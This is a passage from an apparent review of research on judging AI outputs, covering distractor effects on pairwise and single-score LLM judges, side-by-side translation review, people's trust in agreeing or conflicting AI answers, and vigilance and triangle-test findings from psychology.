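Distinction bias can also lead to bad choices. In another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments, students chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students got one of these options without hearing about the other. Those who got the larger chocolate enjoyed it no more than those who got the smaller one (1.65 and 1.94 on a scale from −4 to 4), but they felt much worse writing about a failure than the others did writing about a success (−2.23 and 2.29).

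People who use an AI output usually see only one version of it, so a reviewer who compares several may choose one because of a difference that users would never notice. This is a reasonable worry about style but a weaker objection to comparing outputs for accuracy, because an unnoticed error can still do harm. A tenant who relies on a summary with the wrong notice period may lose money even if the summary reads well.

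### Omissions and confident tone

Suppose a lease requires the tenant to repaint the flat before leaving, and one of two AI summaries omits this. A reviewer who reads only that summary may find nothing wrong, because nothing in the text points to the missing clause. If the other summary mentions repainting, the omission becomes easy to see when the two are compared. Completeness is hard to judge from one summary alone, whereas a spelling mistake is easy to notice without a comparison.

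Tone can stand out in the same way. One summary might say that the notice period "is 60 days" and another that it "appears to be 60 days". Either would seem fine alone, but side by side the first sounds better informed, even though both give the same correct figure.

A simple model shows when such a difference will decide the verdict. Suppose a reviewer compares two outputs by adding up their differences:

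preference for A over B = a × (A's lead in substance) + b × (A's lead in confidence)

Here b should be zero, since confidence is irrelevant to the question. Suppose instead that the reviewer subtracts three points for each omitted clause and adds one for each step of confidence. If A omits one more clause than B but is one step more confident, A scores −3 + 1 = −2 relative to B, and the reviewer rightly prefers B. If A is four steps more confident, it scores −3 + 4 = 1, and the reviewer wrongly prefers A. If the two are equal in substance, the reviewer prefers the more confident one for any positive b, unless they call a tie.

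Reviewers who score outputs one at a time usually round their scores, so a feature that shifts their judgment by a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale will often not change the final score. Rounding therefore gives some protection against the influence of a confident tone, but it also means that a real fault of the same size will often go unpenalized.

### Distractors in pairwise verdicts

A distractor is a feature that sways a verdict even though it is irrelevant to the question asked. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much distractors sway AI judges that score answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and judges that choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. The four judges were two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the experimenters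 combined the results.

The first set of tests used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three instructions, along with versions that also followed them but were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The experimenters told the judges to consider only the formatting, which a program could check. By that criterion, the two answers in each pair were equally good.

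The second set used MT-Bench, a collection of 80 questions with answers from six AI models available in 2023. The experimenters first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the losing answer to add a distractor, with instructions to leave all facts and mistakes unchanged. A flip means the judge switched to preferring the rewritten answer.

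| Judge | Flips, single scores | Flips, pairs | Ties on equal answers, single scores | Ties on equal answers, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Judgments flipped roughly 35% of the time when judges compared pairs and roughly 9% of the time when they gave single scores. The three distractors had nearly the same effect, and the large judges were no more resistant to them than the small ones.

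The tie rates are weaker evidence than they look. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would score all equal pairs as ties but would be useless. The scores were averages weighted by the model's probabilities. Two such averages would rarely match exactly without rounding, so the tie rate must also depend on how coarsely the experimenters rounded them.

A better test compared a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. Without distractors, pairwise verdicts and single scores both usually identified the better answer. When the experimenters made the faulty answer more assertive, the accuracy of single scores hardly changed, but that of pairwise verdicts fell sharply, mainly for answers that broke only one or two instructions. This fits the model above, in which a large enough fault outweighs tone. The test used only the two larger judges and one distractor,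 assertiveness.

A flipped verdict isn't necessarily wrong. Some MT-Bench answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, and o3-mini may have made them clearer as well as more assertive. If so, some flips were reasonable, and the scores for answers judged one at a time may have been too coarse to reflect the improvement. The formatting tests don't have this problem.

Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six models from the judges' verdicts, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking and much less in the ranking from single scores. The single-score ranking was more stable but not obviously good, since it had put GPT-4, probably the strongest of the six models, in the bottom three.

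These results may not carry over to current judges. All four models date from 2024 and judged without written reasoning. The experiments left out GPT models, partly because those models had written or edited the test data. They also tested only three distractors, and their only objective criterion was formatting.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a different distractor, the language of the answer, on seven judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.1 and two Qwen3 models. They gave each judge a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which suggests that they favoured English answers. The result for GPT-5.1 is less certain because the researchers tested it with the answers in only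 one order. Scoring outputs separately doesn't remove every distractor either, since Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges scoring one answer at a time gave lower scores to answers in less widely used languages.

Earlier research by Hosking and colleagues, cited by Tripathi and colleagues, found a similar bias towards assertive text among human reviewers. However, in the translation experiment by Popov and colleagues, people who reviewed translations side by side found more errors without a drop in precision. They had to mark specific errors, which leaves less room for tone to affect the result than choosing a winner does.

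### Cycles and third options

If comparison changes the weight of each feature, the weights may also differ from pair to pair. A reviewer might prefer output A to B because A is more complete, B to C because B is more concise, and C to A because C sounds more confident. These preferences are intransitive, so they can't be reproduced by giving each output a single quality score, because A would have to score higher than itself.

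Tripathi and colleagues looked for these cycles in UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers. They found them in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B, far below the 25% that random choices without ties would produce. The rates were slightly lower, at 8.5% and 6.0%, when the judges compared the answers only on how well they followed instructions.

A third output can also change the order of the other two. The experimenters asked for a ranking of A, B and C, then replaced C with D and asked again. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When the replaced answer came first in the list, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%, so position also matters. A reversal could mean that C and D drew attention to different features, or that A and B were so close that any small disturbance would change their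 order.

### Picking a winner between near-equals

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge two answers to each of 29 tasks. They compared each pair 50 times, in random order and with ties allowed, and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers were good and closely matched, with overall averages of 9.3 and 9.4. Within a pair, the average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

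The judges still usually named a winner. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. All 50 verdicts were the same for about three in ten tasks, but for another 28% of tasks, more than a fifth differed from the most common verdict.

Yagubyan concludes that pairwise choices can produce a winner even when the difference between two outputs is weak or non-existent. This is convincing for the unstable pairs, because a single comparison would produce a winner in most of them, and the result would look just like a solid preference.

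For the stable pairs, the small gaps in scores don't show that the answers were equally good. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about

0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12 points

The average gaps were 1.6 and 3 times this size, so some of them probably reflect real differences in the judges' ratings. The averages were also above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. When a judge chose the same answer 50 times with the order of the answers randomized, it was responding to something in the answers, but the data don't show whether that was quality or a distractor.

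Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict helps with the unstable pairs. On average, the majority of 11 verdicts had a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Repetition doesn't help with distractors, because a judge biased toward confident prose will still have that bias when the comparison is repeated.

### What single scores miss

Single scores are also noisy. In Yagubyan's data, about 45% of the variation came from the judge giving the same answer different scores on different occasions. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, much more than the typical gap between two answers' scores.

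The scores are also coarse. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the most probable scores tied in 35% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for GPT-4o. Using a 99-point scale instead of a nine-point one lowered the tie rate to 24% for Llama but raised it to 20% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o also agreed with human reviewers more often when it compared answers. On MT-Bench pairs where the reviewers were unanimous, and with written reasoning allowed, GPT-4o matched them 83.6% of the time when it scored answers separately and 87.3% when it chose between them. Part of this gain could come from distractors that swayed both GPT-4o and the reviewers, such as confident prose, since the reviewers had also compared answers in pairs.

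Smaller judges often did worse with pairs, especially without reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, agreed with people 81.6% of the time when it scored answers one at a time without reasoning. When it chose between two answers, it agreed with them 75.4% of the time with reasoning and only 33.4% without. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs without reasoning, which may have exaggerated the problem for their small judges. The lack of reasoning is less likely to explain the results for their two large judges, because GPT-4o was still better at choosing than at scoring when it gave no reasoning.

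A judge may also draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in the wrong place. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, tested judges on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer contained invented information. They reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Without special training, GPT 5.6 scored 76.1% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 78.6%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 74.5%.

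Training Qwen3-8B on labelled single answers raised its score to 87.9%. The researchers then added pairs of answers to the same question, where one met the criterion and the other did not, and tried to keep everything else the same, including style, length and topic. Training on both the single answers and the pairs raised the score to 90.4%, even though the model judged only one answer at a time in the final test. Training on the pairs alone gave 75.9%, so the pairs were useful mainly as a supplement.

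### When the largest difference is the one that matters

Comparing two outputs gives weight to whatever differs between them. Zangooei and colleagues built pairs that differed only in the feature that mattered, and these pairs helped the judge learn to recognise it. In the formatting tests by Tripathi and colleagues, judges picked winners between outputs of equal quality that differed only in irrelevant features. Comparison is most likely to help when the largest difference is relevant to the question, and to mislead when the relevant differences are small and the irrelevant ones are large.

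Reviewers can't always know in advance whether a comparison will draw their attention to facts or to style, but they can make a focus on facts more likely. Two summaries from the same model and prompt will probably be more alike in tone and length than summaries from two different models, so any differences between them are more likely to be factual. If the summaries come from different models, an editor could put them into a common format first. Reviewers can also answer a narrow question, such as whether each summary gives the right notice period, before saying which they prefer.

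## What happens when people review several AI outputs at once

Several experiments have varied how many AI outputs people see together. The most direct ones are in translation, where professionals mark errors in texts. In others, people read AI answers to a question or take advice from several AI systems. Few of these experiments used gold labels, so most of their results are about consistency, speed or trust rather than how many errors people caught.

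### Marking the same mistake in both translations

When two translations of a passage contain the same mistake, a reviewer should mark it in both. Song and colleagues found that professional translators often failed to do this when they saw one translation at a time. The table shows how consistently they marked the same words as wrong in two translations that shared a mistake.

| Pair of translations | Single review | Side-by-side review |
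|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese–English, never shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English–German, shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| English–German, never shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% |

In the rows for pairs never shown together, consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points. The experimenters formed five pairs of translation systems for each language, so translators might see A next to B and C next to D, but never A next to C. Song and colleagues suggest that practice with comparisons made the translators more alert to errors in general. But the year that passed between the single and the side-by-side reviews could also explain the rise.

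These pairs can therefore serve as a rough control. Subtracting their gain from the gain for pairs shown together leaves about 21 points for Chinese to English and 16 for English to German, which is a more cautious estimate of the effect of side-by-side display.

Reviewers can become more consistent without catching more errors. Suppose two translations contain the same mistake, and a reviewer notices it on half of all readings. If the reviewer sees the translations one at a time, they mark the mistake in both 25% of the time, in only one 50% of the time, and in neither 25% of the time. If both are on the screen, and the reviewer reads only the first closely and copies any mark to the second, they mark the mistake in both half the time and in neither half the time. Among mistakes noticed at least once, the share marked in both translations rises from 33% to 100%, but the hit rate stays at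 50%. The hit rate would rise to 75% if the reviewer read both translations closely and copied marks in both directions.

Some evidence suggests that the translators did find more errors side by side. For Chinese to English, they marked more major accuracy errors than in single review, partly because they now classed some terminology or style problems as accuracy problems. Song and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen passages from one translation system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had marked side by side but not in single review. However, they had picked the system with the largest increase in such errors. A full test would also count the errors that translators caught in single review but missed side by side. For English to German, the mix of error types hardly changed.

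Comparing translations may help reviewers only a little, because most translation errors are visible without a comparison. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked four professional translators to mark errors in English-to-Portuguese translations, first without the English text and a week later with it. The researchers judged that a reader could have spotted 325 of the 333 reported errors from the Portuguese alone. The exceptions included an omitted sentence and a "steep" mountain ridge translated as "incredible", both of which a second translation could have exposed. The count covers only reported errors, so it probably understates how many are hard to see. The translators also reviewed some translations singly and others in pairs, but these were different texts, so the results don't show which method works better.

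Side-by-side review also produced more ties between systems, which Song and colleagues had deliberately paired for similar quality. For Chinese to English, the translators' error marks gave both translations the same score in 7.4% of cases when reviewed one at a time and 16.6% when reviewed side by side. The AI judges, in contrast, rarely declared a tie when comparing two equally good answers. This difference is probably because the translators were marking errors rather than picking winners. Translators who see both translations are less likely to mark a shared mistake in only one, which would unfairly lower that translation's score.

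### Faster reviews with fewer marks

Zouhar and colleagues measured more aspects of the work, using 97 passages from 38 documents. The table gives their results for one to four translations on screen at once. The last row is the average of the scores they report for nine AI systems and one human translator.

| | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 77.8 s | 55.4 s | 53.7 s | 59.3 s |
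| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Time per marked error | 40.5 s | 42.2 s | 35.3 s | 38.2 s |
| Gap between two reviewers' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Gap between one reviewer's repeated scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Stability of the ranking | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Average score out of 100 | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

Nearly all the time saved came from going from one translation to two. This makes sense if reviewers save time mainly by not rereading the source text for each translation. But reviewers also marked fewer errors. With three translations on the screen, the time per passage fell by 31% while the time per marked error fell by only 13%, so much of the saving may come from marking fewer errors.

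The results on agreement are mixed. Two reviewers' scores were closest with three translations on the screen. When a reviewer scored the same translation more than once, the scores were further apart with two or three translations on the screen than with one, and closest with four. Ranking stability, which measures how well a ranking based on part of the data matches the ranking based on all of it, barely differed between the displays.

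All ten sources of translations received higher average scores in every side-by-side display than in single review. The higher scores and fewer marks suggest that reviewers became more lenient, but without gold labels, we can't tell whether that was an improvement. Different people also reviewed the same document in different displays, so differences between reviewers may explain some of the change.

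The experiment by Popov and colleagues did have gold labels, and its reviewers caught more errors when they saw outputs side by side. But those reviewers had no formal training in translation, whereas Zouhar and colleagues hired professionals. People who miss more errors when they see only one version may benefit more from seeing a second.

Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether a strong translation lowered the scores of the translations shown beside it. On average, a translation scored about half a point lower out of 100 when a stronger one was on the screen. Their largest estimate was 1.4 points, for screens with three translations. Both figures are small compared with the gap of more than 16 points between the best and worst systems.

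Scores for translations on the same screen also tended to be close together. With three on the screen, they differed by 12.9 points on average, compared with 17.8 for translations on different screens and 22.2 when each screen held only one. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of better calibration. It could also mean that reviewers gave neighbouring translations similar scores despite differences in quality.

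Better instructions can matter as much as the number of outputs shown at once. In a smaller trial, all reviewers saw one translation at a time, but some had clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a rating scale that described each step. Those reviewers marked 3.5 errors per passage, compared with 2.8 for the others, and took about 11% longer. The gap between two reviewers' scores was also smaller, at 13.4 points instead of 15.9. In the main experiment, showing reviewers three translations at once instead of one narrowed the gap by a similar amount, but they marked fewer errors.

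### When answers disagree

Unlike translators, who see the source text, people who ask an AI system a question often have only its answer. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Each passage was at most 180 words long, with supporting details that matched its answer. Participants first gave their own answer, then read the passages and answered three questions about them. They weren't allowed to look anything up.

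Conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI system's ability by 0.16 standard deviations. After adjusting for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct, the researchers found that conflicting passages also raised the share of questions answered correctly by 0.13 standard deviations. Without the adjustment, people who saw conflicting passages scored about the same as people who saw consistent ones.

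The gain was larger, at 0.24 standard deviations, for the question about which country had the most laureates. This question is close to a test of error detection, because anyone who answered "Germany" had accepted the planted mistake. People did worse on it if the first passage they read was wrong.

Lee and colleagues also counted how many people dropped their own answer for the one that the passages favoured. This table combines their figures.

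| Passages shown | Started wrong and switched to the correct answer | Started right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, almost everyone followed them, including 18 of the 19 people who had known the correct answer. A single dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the majority, but it reduced switches to right answers about as much as switches to wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in criterion (how readily people switch) with no gain in sensitivity (how well they tell right from wrong). The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

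Earlier research on second opinions found something similar. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on an AI system when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the system was right. Disagreement is most useful when people can check the answers. Lee and colleagues had ruled out checking, so their participants could only guess which passage to believe. Some chose the one that seemed more logical or fluent, which leaves them open to the distractors discussed in the previous section.

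### When agreement looks like proof

Mishra and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which people see that several assessments agree. They had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's assessments from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

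The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether its two parts agreed or conflicted. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people who could see that the parts agreed followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the parts conflict didn't change their decisions.

In ordinary use, agreement is often a sign that an answer is correct, so trusting it wasn't necessarily unreasonable. The experiment shows that people may keep trusting agreement even when it says nothing about correctness. The experiment also differs from reviewing separate outputs, because the two assessments were parts of one system's advice and people always saw a combined recommendation too. That may be why conflict between the assessments had no effect here, while conflict made Lee and colleagues' participants more reluctant to follow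 the majority.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, nearly all of them students, three displays of GPT-4's answers to the same question: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted. The type of display had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers suggest that people may not have read all ten answers closely.

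In interviews, one participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought that ten matching answers showed the model was confident and perhaps drawing on a reliable source. Disagreement between answers had less predictable effects. One person concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, while another took the variety as a sign of wide knowledge.

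One question, a logic puzzle about three women, shows how badly following the majority can mislead a reader. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa, who has a brother, is the youngest in hers. The puzzle asks which of the women has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in the plain display began by naming Keira, the one woman who cannot have an elder sibling. As in version C of the lease example, the minority was correct. A reader who noticed the split and worked through the puzzle would have found the answer easily.

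*Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, similarly found that they had more confidence in a pattern or function call if it appeared repeatedly in a list of suggestions. The first suggestion they saw also influenced them disproportionately, much as the first passage did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

### Two, three or fifty

Lee and colleagues found that two passages helped people more than three, although they had expected the opposite because a larger set is more likely to include a correct passage. Conflict between passages improved the answers of people who read two, but had no significant effect on the answers of those who read three. They also reweighted their data to simulate AI systems with accuracies from 50% to 98%. Across that range, showing two passages improved answers compared with showing one, while showing three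 generally made them worse.

One explanation is that people can go with the majority when they see three passages but not when they see two. If an AI system is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, two passages will disagree 42% of the time, and the reader then has to weigh the arguments or fall back on what they already know. Three passages always have a majority, and some participants said they followed it.

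But this cannot be the whole explanation. For the same system, the majority of three passages would be right 78% of the time, so voting should do better than trusting a single passage. Lee and colleagues think the extra reading also played a part, and that people with three passages may have skimmed them.

They recommend showing one output when a system is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. The first half of this advice fits poorly with their simulation, in which the benefit of two passages grew as accuracy increased. A very accurate system rarely contradicts itself, so this benefit can't come mainly from contradictions between the passages. People may have remembered more after reading the same facts twice. All these results come from a single question about Nobel prizes.

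Three outputs did help in an experiment where people had less to read. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The 348 participants included some in a second study on how human the AI advisers seemed. Each person made a first guess, saw short advice from one, three or five AI models, one after another, and then gave a final answer. Every model was right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases.

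People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but having five advisers did not improve accuracy further. People relied too much on advice that was unanimous or nearly unanimous. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wider disagreement confused people.

The models were all decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, which would have made the fourth and fifth opinions less valuable. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three models would have been right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research showing that people who choose among pieces of advice usually do worse than a simple average or majority vote. People may therefore lose some of the possible benefit of extra outputs when they have to combine them.

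For translation, Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three outputs at a time. Asked how many they could handle, their reviewers answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. These experiments don't establish a single best number, but none showed much benefit beyond three.

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, interviewed eight people who build or study AI systems. All of them inspected outputs by hand, and one start-up founder had printed out a thousand and read every one. The researchers then built a display that arranges outputs in a grid and highlights similarities and differences. They compared it with a plain scrolling list in a test with 24 graduate students.

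The new display made no clear difference when people reviewed nine versions of an email, which most could read in under three minutes. In the other task, the students listed the differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found significantly more differences with the new display and kept working for 9.7 minutes on average instead of 8.8. With the plain list, many forgot what they had concluded about one model while scrolling through answers from the other.

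This experiment compared two ways of showing many outputs, but did not compare either with showing a single output. It also counted the differences participants noticed, which may be unrelated to errors. Some highlighting could even make errors harder to catch. The most popular feature gave the same colour to sentences with similar wording and position in the text, and one student said this let them skip sentences that resembled earlier ones. In the lease example, "the tenant must give 60 days' notice" and "the tenant must give 30 days' notice" would probably have the same colour, and a reader who skipped the second would miss the error.

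Another view in the same tool seems better suited to checking facts. It lists similar sentences one below the other and greys out the words that match the line above, so the "30" would stand out. But it shows each sentence without its context, which one participant found to be a problem when using the tool to examine possible confusion between trademarks.

### Planted errors in medicine and code

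The clearest test would be to plant known errors in realistic outputs and vary only how many outputs people see at once. Such experiments are hard to find for medicine, code or law, but researchers have studied parts of the question.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The experimenters had made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

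The radiologists saw only one suggestion per case. A different second suggestion might have alerted them to the mistake in the first. If the second had repeated the mistake, the results on agreement suggest that even more of them would have accepted it. An experiment could test this by giving some radiologists a correct second suggestion and others one that repeats the mistake.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), participants received five AI suggestions for each of two programming tasks. Two of the five were correct for one task, and none were correct for the other. Everyone saw all five, and the experimenters varied only whether a live display showed the results of running the code, so the study can't show whether five suggestions are easier to check than one. The same materials would suit a test of that question if a second group saw the suggestions one at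 a time, because they include both a batch with some correct outputs and a batch with none.

### What each study measured

In the table, a dash means that the study didn't measure the outcome or that its results don't bear on how outputs are shown.

| Study | What people saw | Errors caught or correct decisions | Agreement or consistency | Speed | Trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues | Translations singly or side by side | Recall rose from 31.8% to 39.3% | – | Slightly faster side by side | – |
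| Song and colleagues | One or two translations | No gold labels; more major accuracy errors marked in Chinese–English | Higher with two | – | – |
| Zouhar and colleagues | One to four translations | No gold labels; fewer errors marked with several | Mixed | Faster with several | – |
| Lee and colleagues | One to three passages | Better answers with two passages, not with three | – | – | Lower when passages conflicted |
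| Swoopes and colleagues | One or ten answers | – | – | – | No significant effect |
| Gero and colleagues | Nine or 50 outputs, in a plain list or with highlighting | More differences noticed with highlighting at 50; errors not counted | – | More time spent with highlighting at 50 | – |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Advice from one, three or five AI models | More accurate with three than one; no further gain with five | – | – | Too high when advice was nearly unanimous |
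| Mishra and colleagues | Combined advice, with or without its two parts | No better at telling right advice from wrong | – | – | Higher when the parts visibly agreed |

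## The odd one out in perception, inspection and police lineups

Researchers have rarely planted known faults in AI outputs and varied how many outputs people see at once. Psychologists have run similar experiments for decades with tones, smells, X-rays and faces.

An item can be odd because it differs from a standard that the reviewer remembers or looks up, or because it differs from the other items in view. In version A of the lease example, the same summary is odd in both senses, but in version C the summary that differs from the others on the screen is the only correct one.

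### Watching with and without a comparison

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half-hour. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, he found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could restore performance, but urging people to pay attention did not.

Raja Parasuraman (1979) asked whether it matters what people have to compare the signal with. In a simultaneous task, everything people need for the comparison is present. In a successive task, they have to compare what they see or hear with a standard held in memory.

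In Parasuraman's first experiment, people listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, each sound was a burst of noise, and people listened for a tone inside it. In the successive task, each sound was a tone, and people listened for one that was slightly louder than usual. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the successive task at the fast pace.

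The second experiment used two flashing lights. In one simultaneous task, people looked for a flash in which one light was dimmer than the other. In the successive task, both lights became slightly dimmer together, so comparing them didn't help. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task. The simultaneous task is like version A of the lease example, and the successive task is like version B, where all four summaries are wrong in the same way.

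See and colleagues (1995) then combined 42 studies covering 138 conditions. They measured how much sensitivity fell from the start of a session to the end, and divided the drop by a measure of the variation in the data. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Sensitivity fell in most conditions, including many simultaneous ones, so the loss was much more common than Parasuraman had thought.

The effect of having a comparison in view also depended on the materials. For simple sensations such as brightness and loudness, the predicted loss in successive tasks rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest, while in simultaneous tasks it shrank slightly as the pace increased. For letters and digits, the predicted loss instead grew with pace in simultaneous tasks, to about 0.5, and shrank slightly in successive ones. Since text consists of symbols, these results give little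 reason to expect that a second output on the screen will help a tired reviewer stay attentive.

Some researchers doubt that sensitivity falls at all. Thomson and colleagues (2016) pointed out that people in many vigilance tasks almost never raise false alarms. If they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall, so the calculated d′ drops even though their sensitivity may not have. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included some creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to confuse with the targets. Responses to these two kinds of creature alone showed that people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart.

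Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed both the argument and the method. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a different analysis and found a real loss of sensitivity, along with growing reluctance and more lapses, in which people failed to respond. But other researchers applied that analysis to a large existing dataset and found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, again attributed the decline to the criterion.

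The growing reluctance to respond is much better established than the loss of sensitivity. One explanation is that people start by overestimating how common signals are, then respond less often as they learn the true rate. Craig (1978) found strong support for this in 30 published studies. If this explanation also applies to reviewing AI outputs, reviewers who see few faults will flag less and less, whether they see outputs one at a time or in batches.

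### Picking the odd one of three

Food companies often use a triangle test to find out whether a new recipe tastes different. A taster gets three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one. In another test, the taster gets the same kind of set but picks the strongest or sweetest sample. A taster who guesses will be right a third of the time in both tests.

Picking the odd sample is much harder. The same is true for a reviewer with three outputs, one of which is faulty. Suppose the evidence of a fault follows a bell curve for each output, with the faulty output's curve d′ higher than the other two. A reviewer who picks the most suspicious output is right when the faulty one gives the highest reading:

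P(most suspicious) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz

For each possible reading z, this multiplies the likelihood that the faulty output gives it, φ(z − d′), by the chance that both sound outputs give lower readings, Φ(z)². The integral sums these products over all z.

A reviewer who looks for the odd one out instead finds the two outputs that seem most alike and picks the third. This works only if the two sound outputs give the closest pair of readings. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the probability as

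P(odd one out) = 2 ∫ [Φ(b − a) + Φ(−b − a)] φ(z) dz

where a is √3 times z, b is √(2/3) times d′, and z runs from zero upwards. Here z is the gap between the two sound outputs, divided by √2. The two terms in square brackets are the chances that the faulty output lies far enough above them, or far enough below, to stand out.

| d′ | Picks the most suspicious | Picks the odd one out |
|---|---|---|
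| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 48.3% | 35.6% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 41.8% |
| 1.5 | 76.6% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 78.1% |

When faults are subtle, looking for the odd one out is barely better than guessing. Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 1. To have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than chance (at the usual 5% level), an experimenter would need about 16 trials if the reviewers picked the most suspicious output and about 200 if they picked the odd one out.

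Suppose two outputs are sound and give readings of 0.2 and 1.4, while a third is faulty and gives 2.0. The faulty output is the most suspicious, but the sound one at 0.2 looks like the odd one out because 1.4 and 2.0 are closer together. *The Modified Triangle Test* (Bradley and Harmon, 1963) lists twelve possible arrangements of the three readings, only four of which lead to the right choice.

This explains why tasters who have just failed to pick the odd sample can still pick the strongest one more often than chance, a puzzle known as Gridgeman's paradox after the statistician who described it.

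With a d′ of 1, the odd-one-out rule fails on 582 trials in 1,000. On 266 of those trials, the faulty output still gives the highest reading, so the same reviewer with the same impressions would have found it by picking the most suspicious output. That is 46% of the failures, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On only 51 trials in 1,000 does the odd-one-out rule succeed where picking the most suspicious output would fail, because the faulty output gives such a low reading that it stands out as unusually sound.

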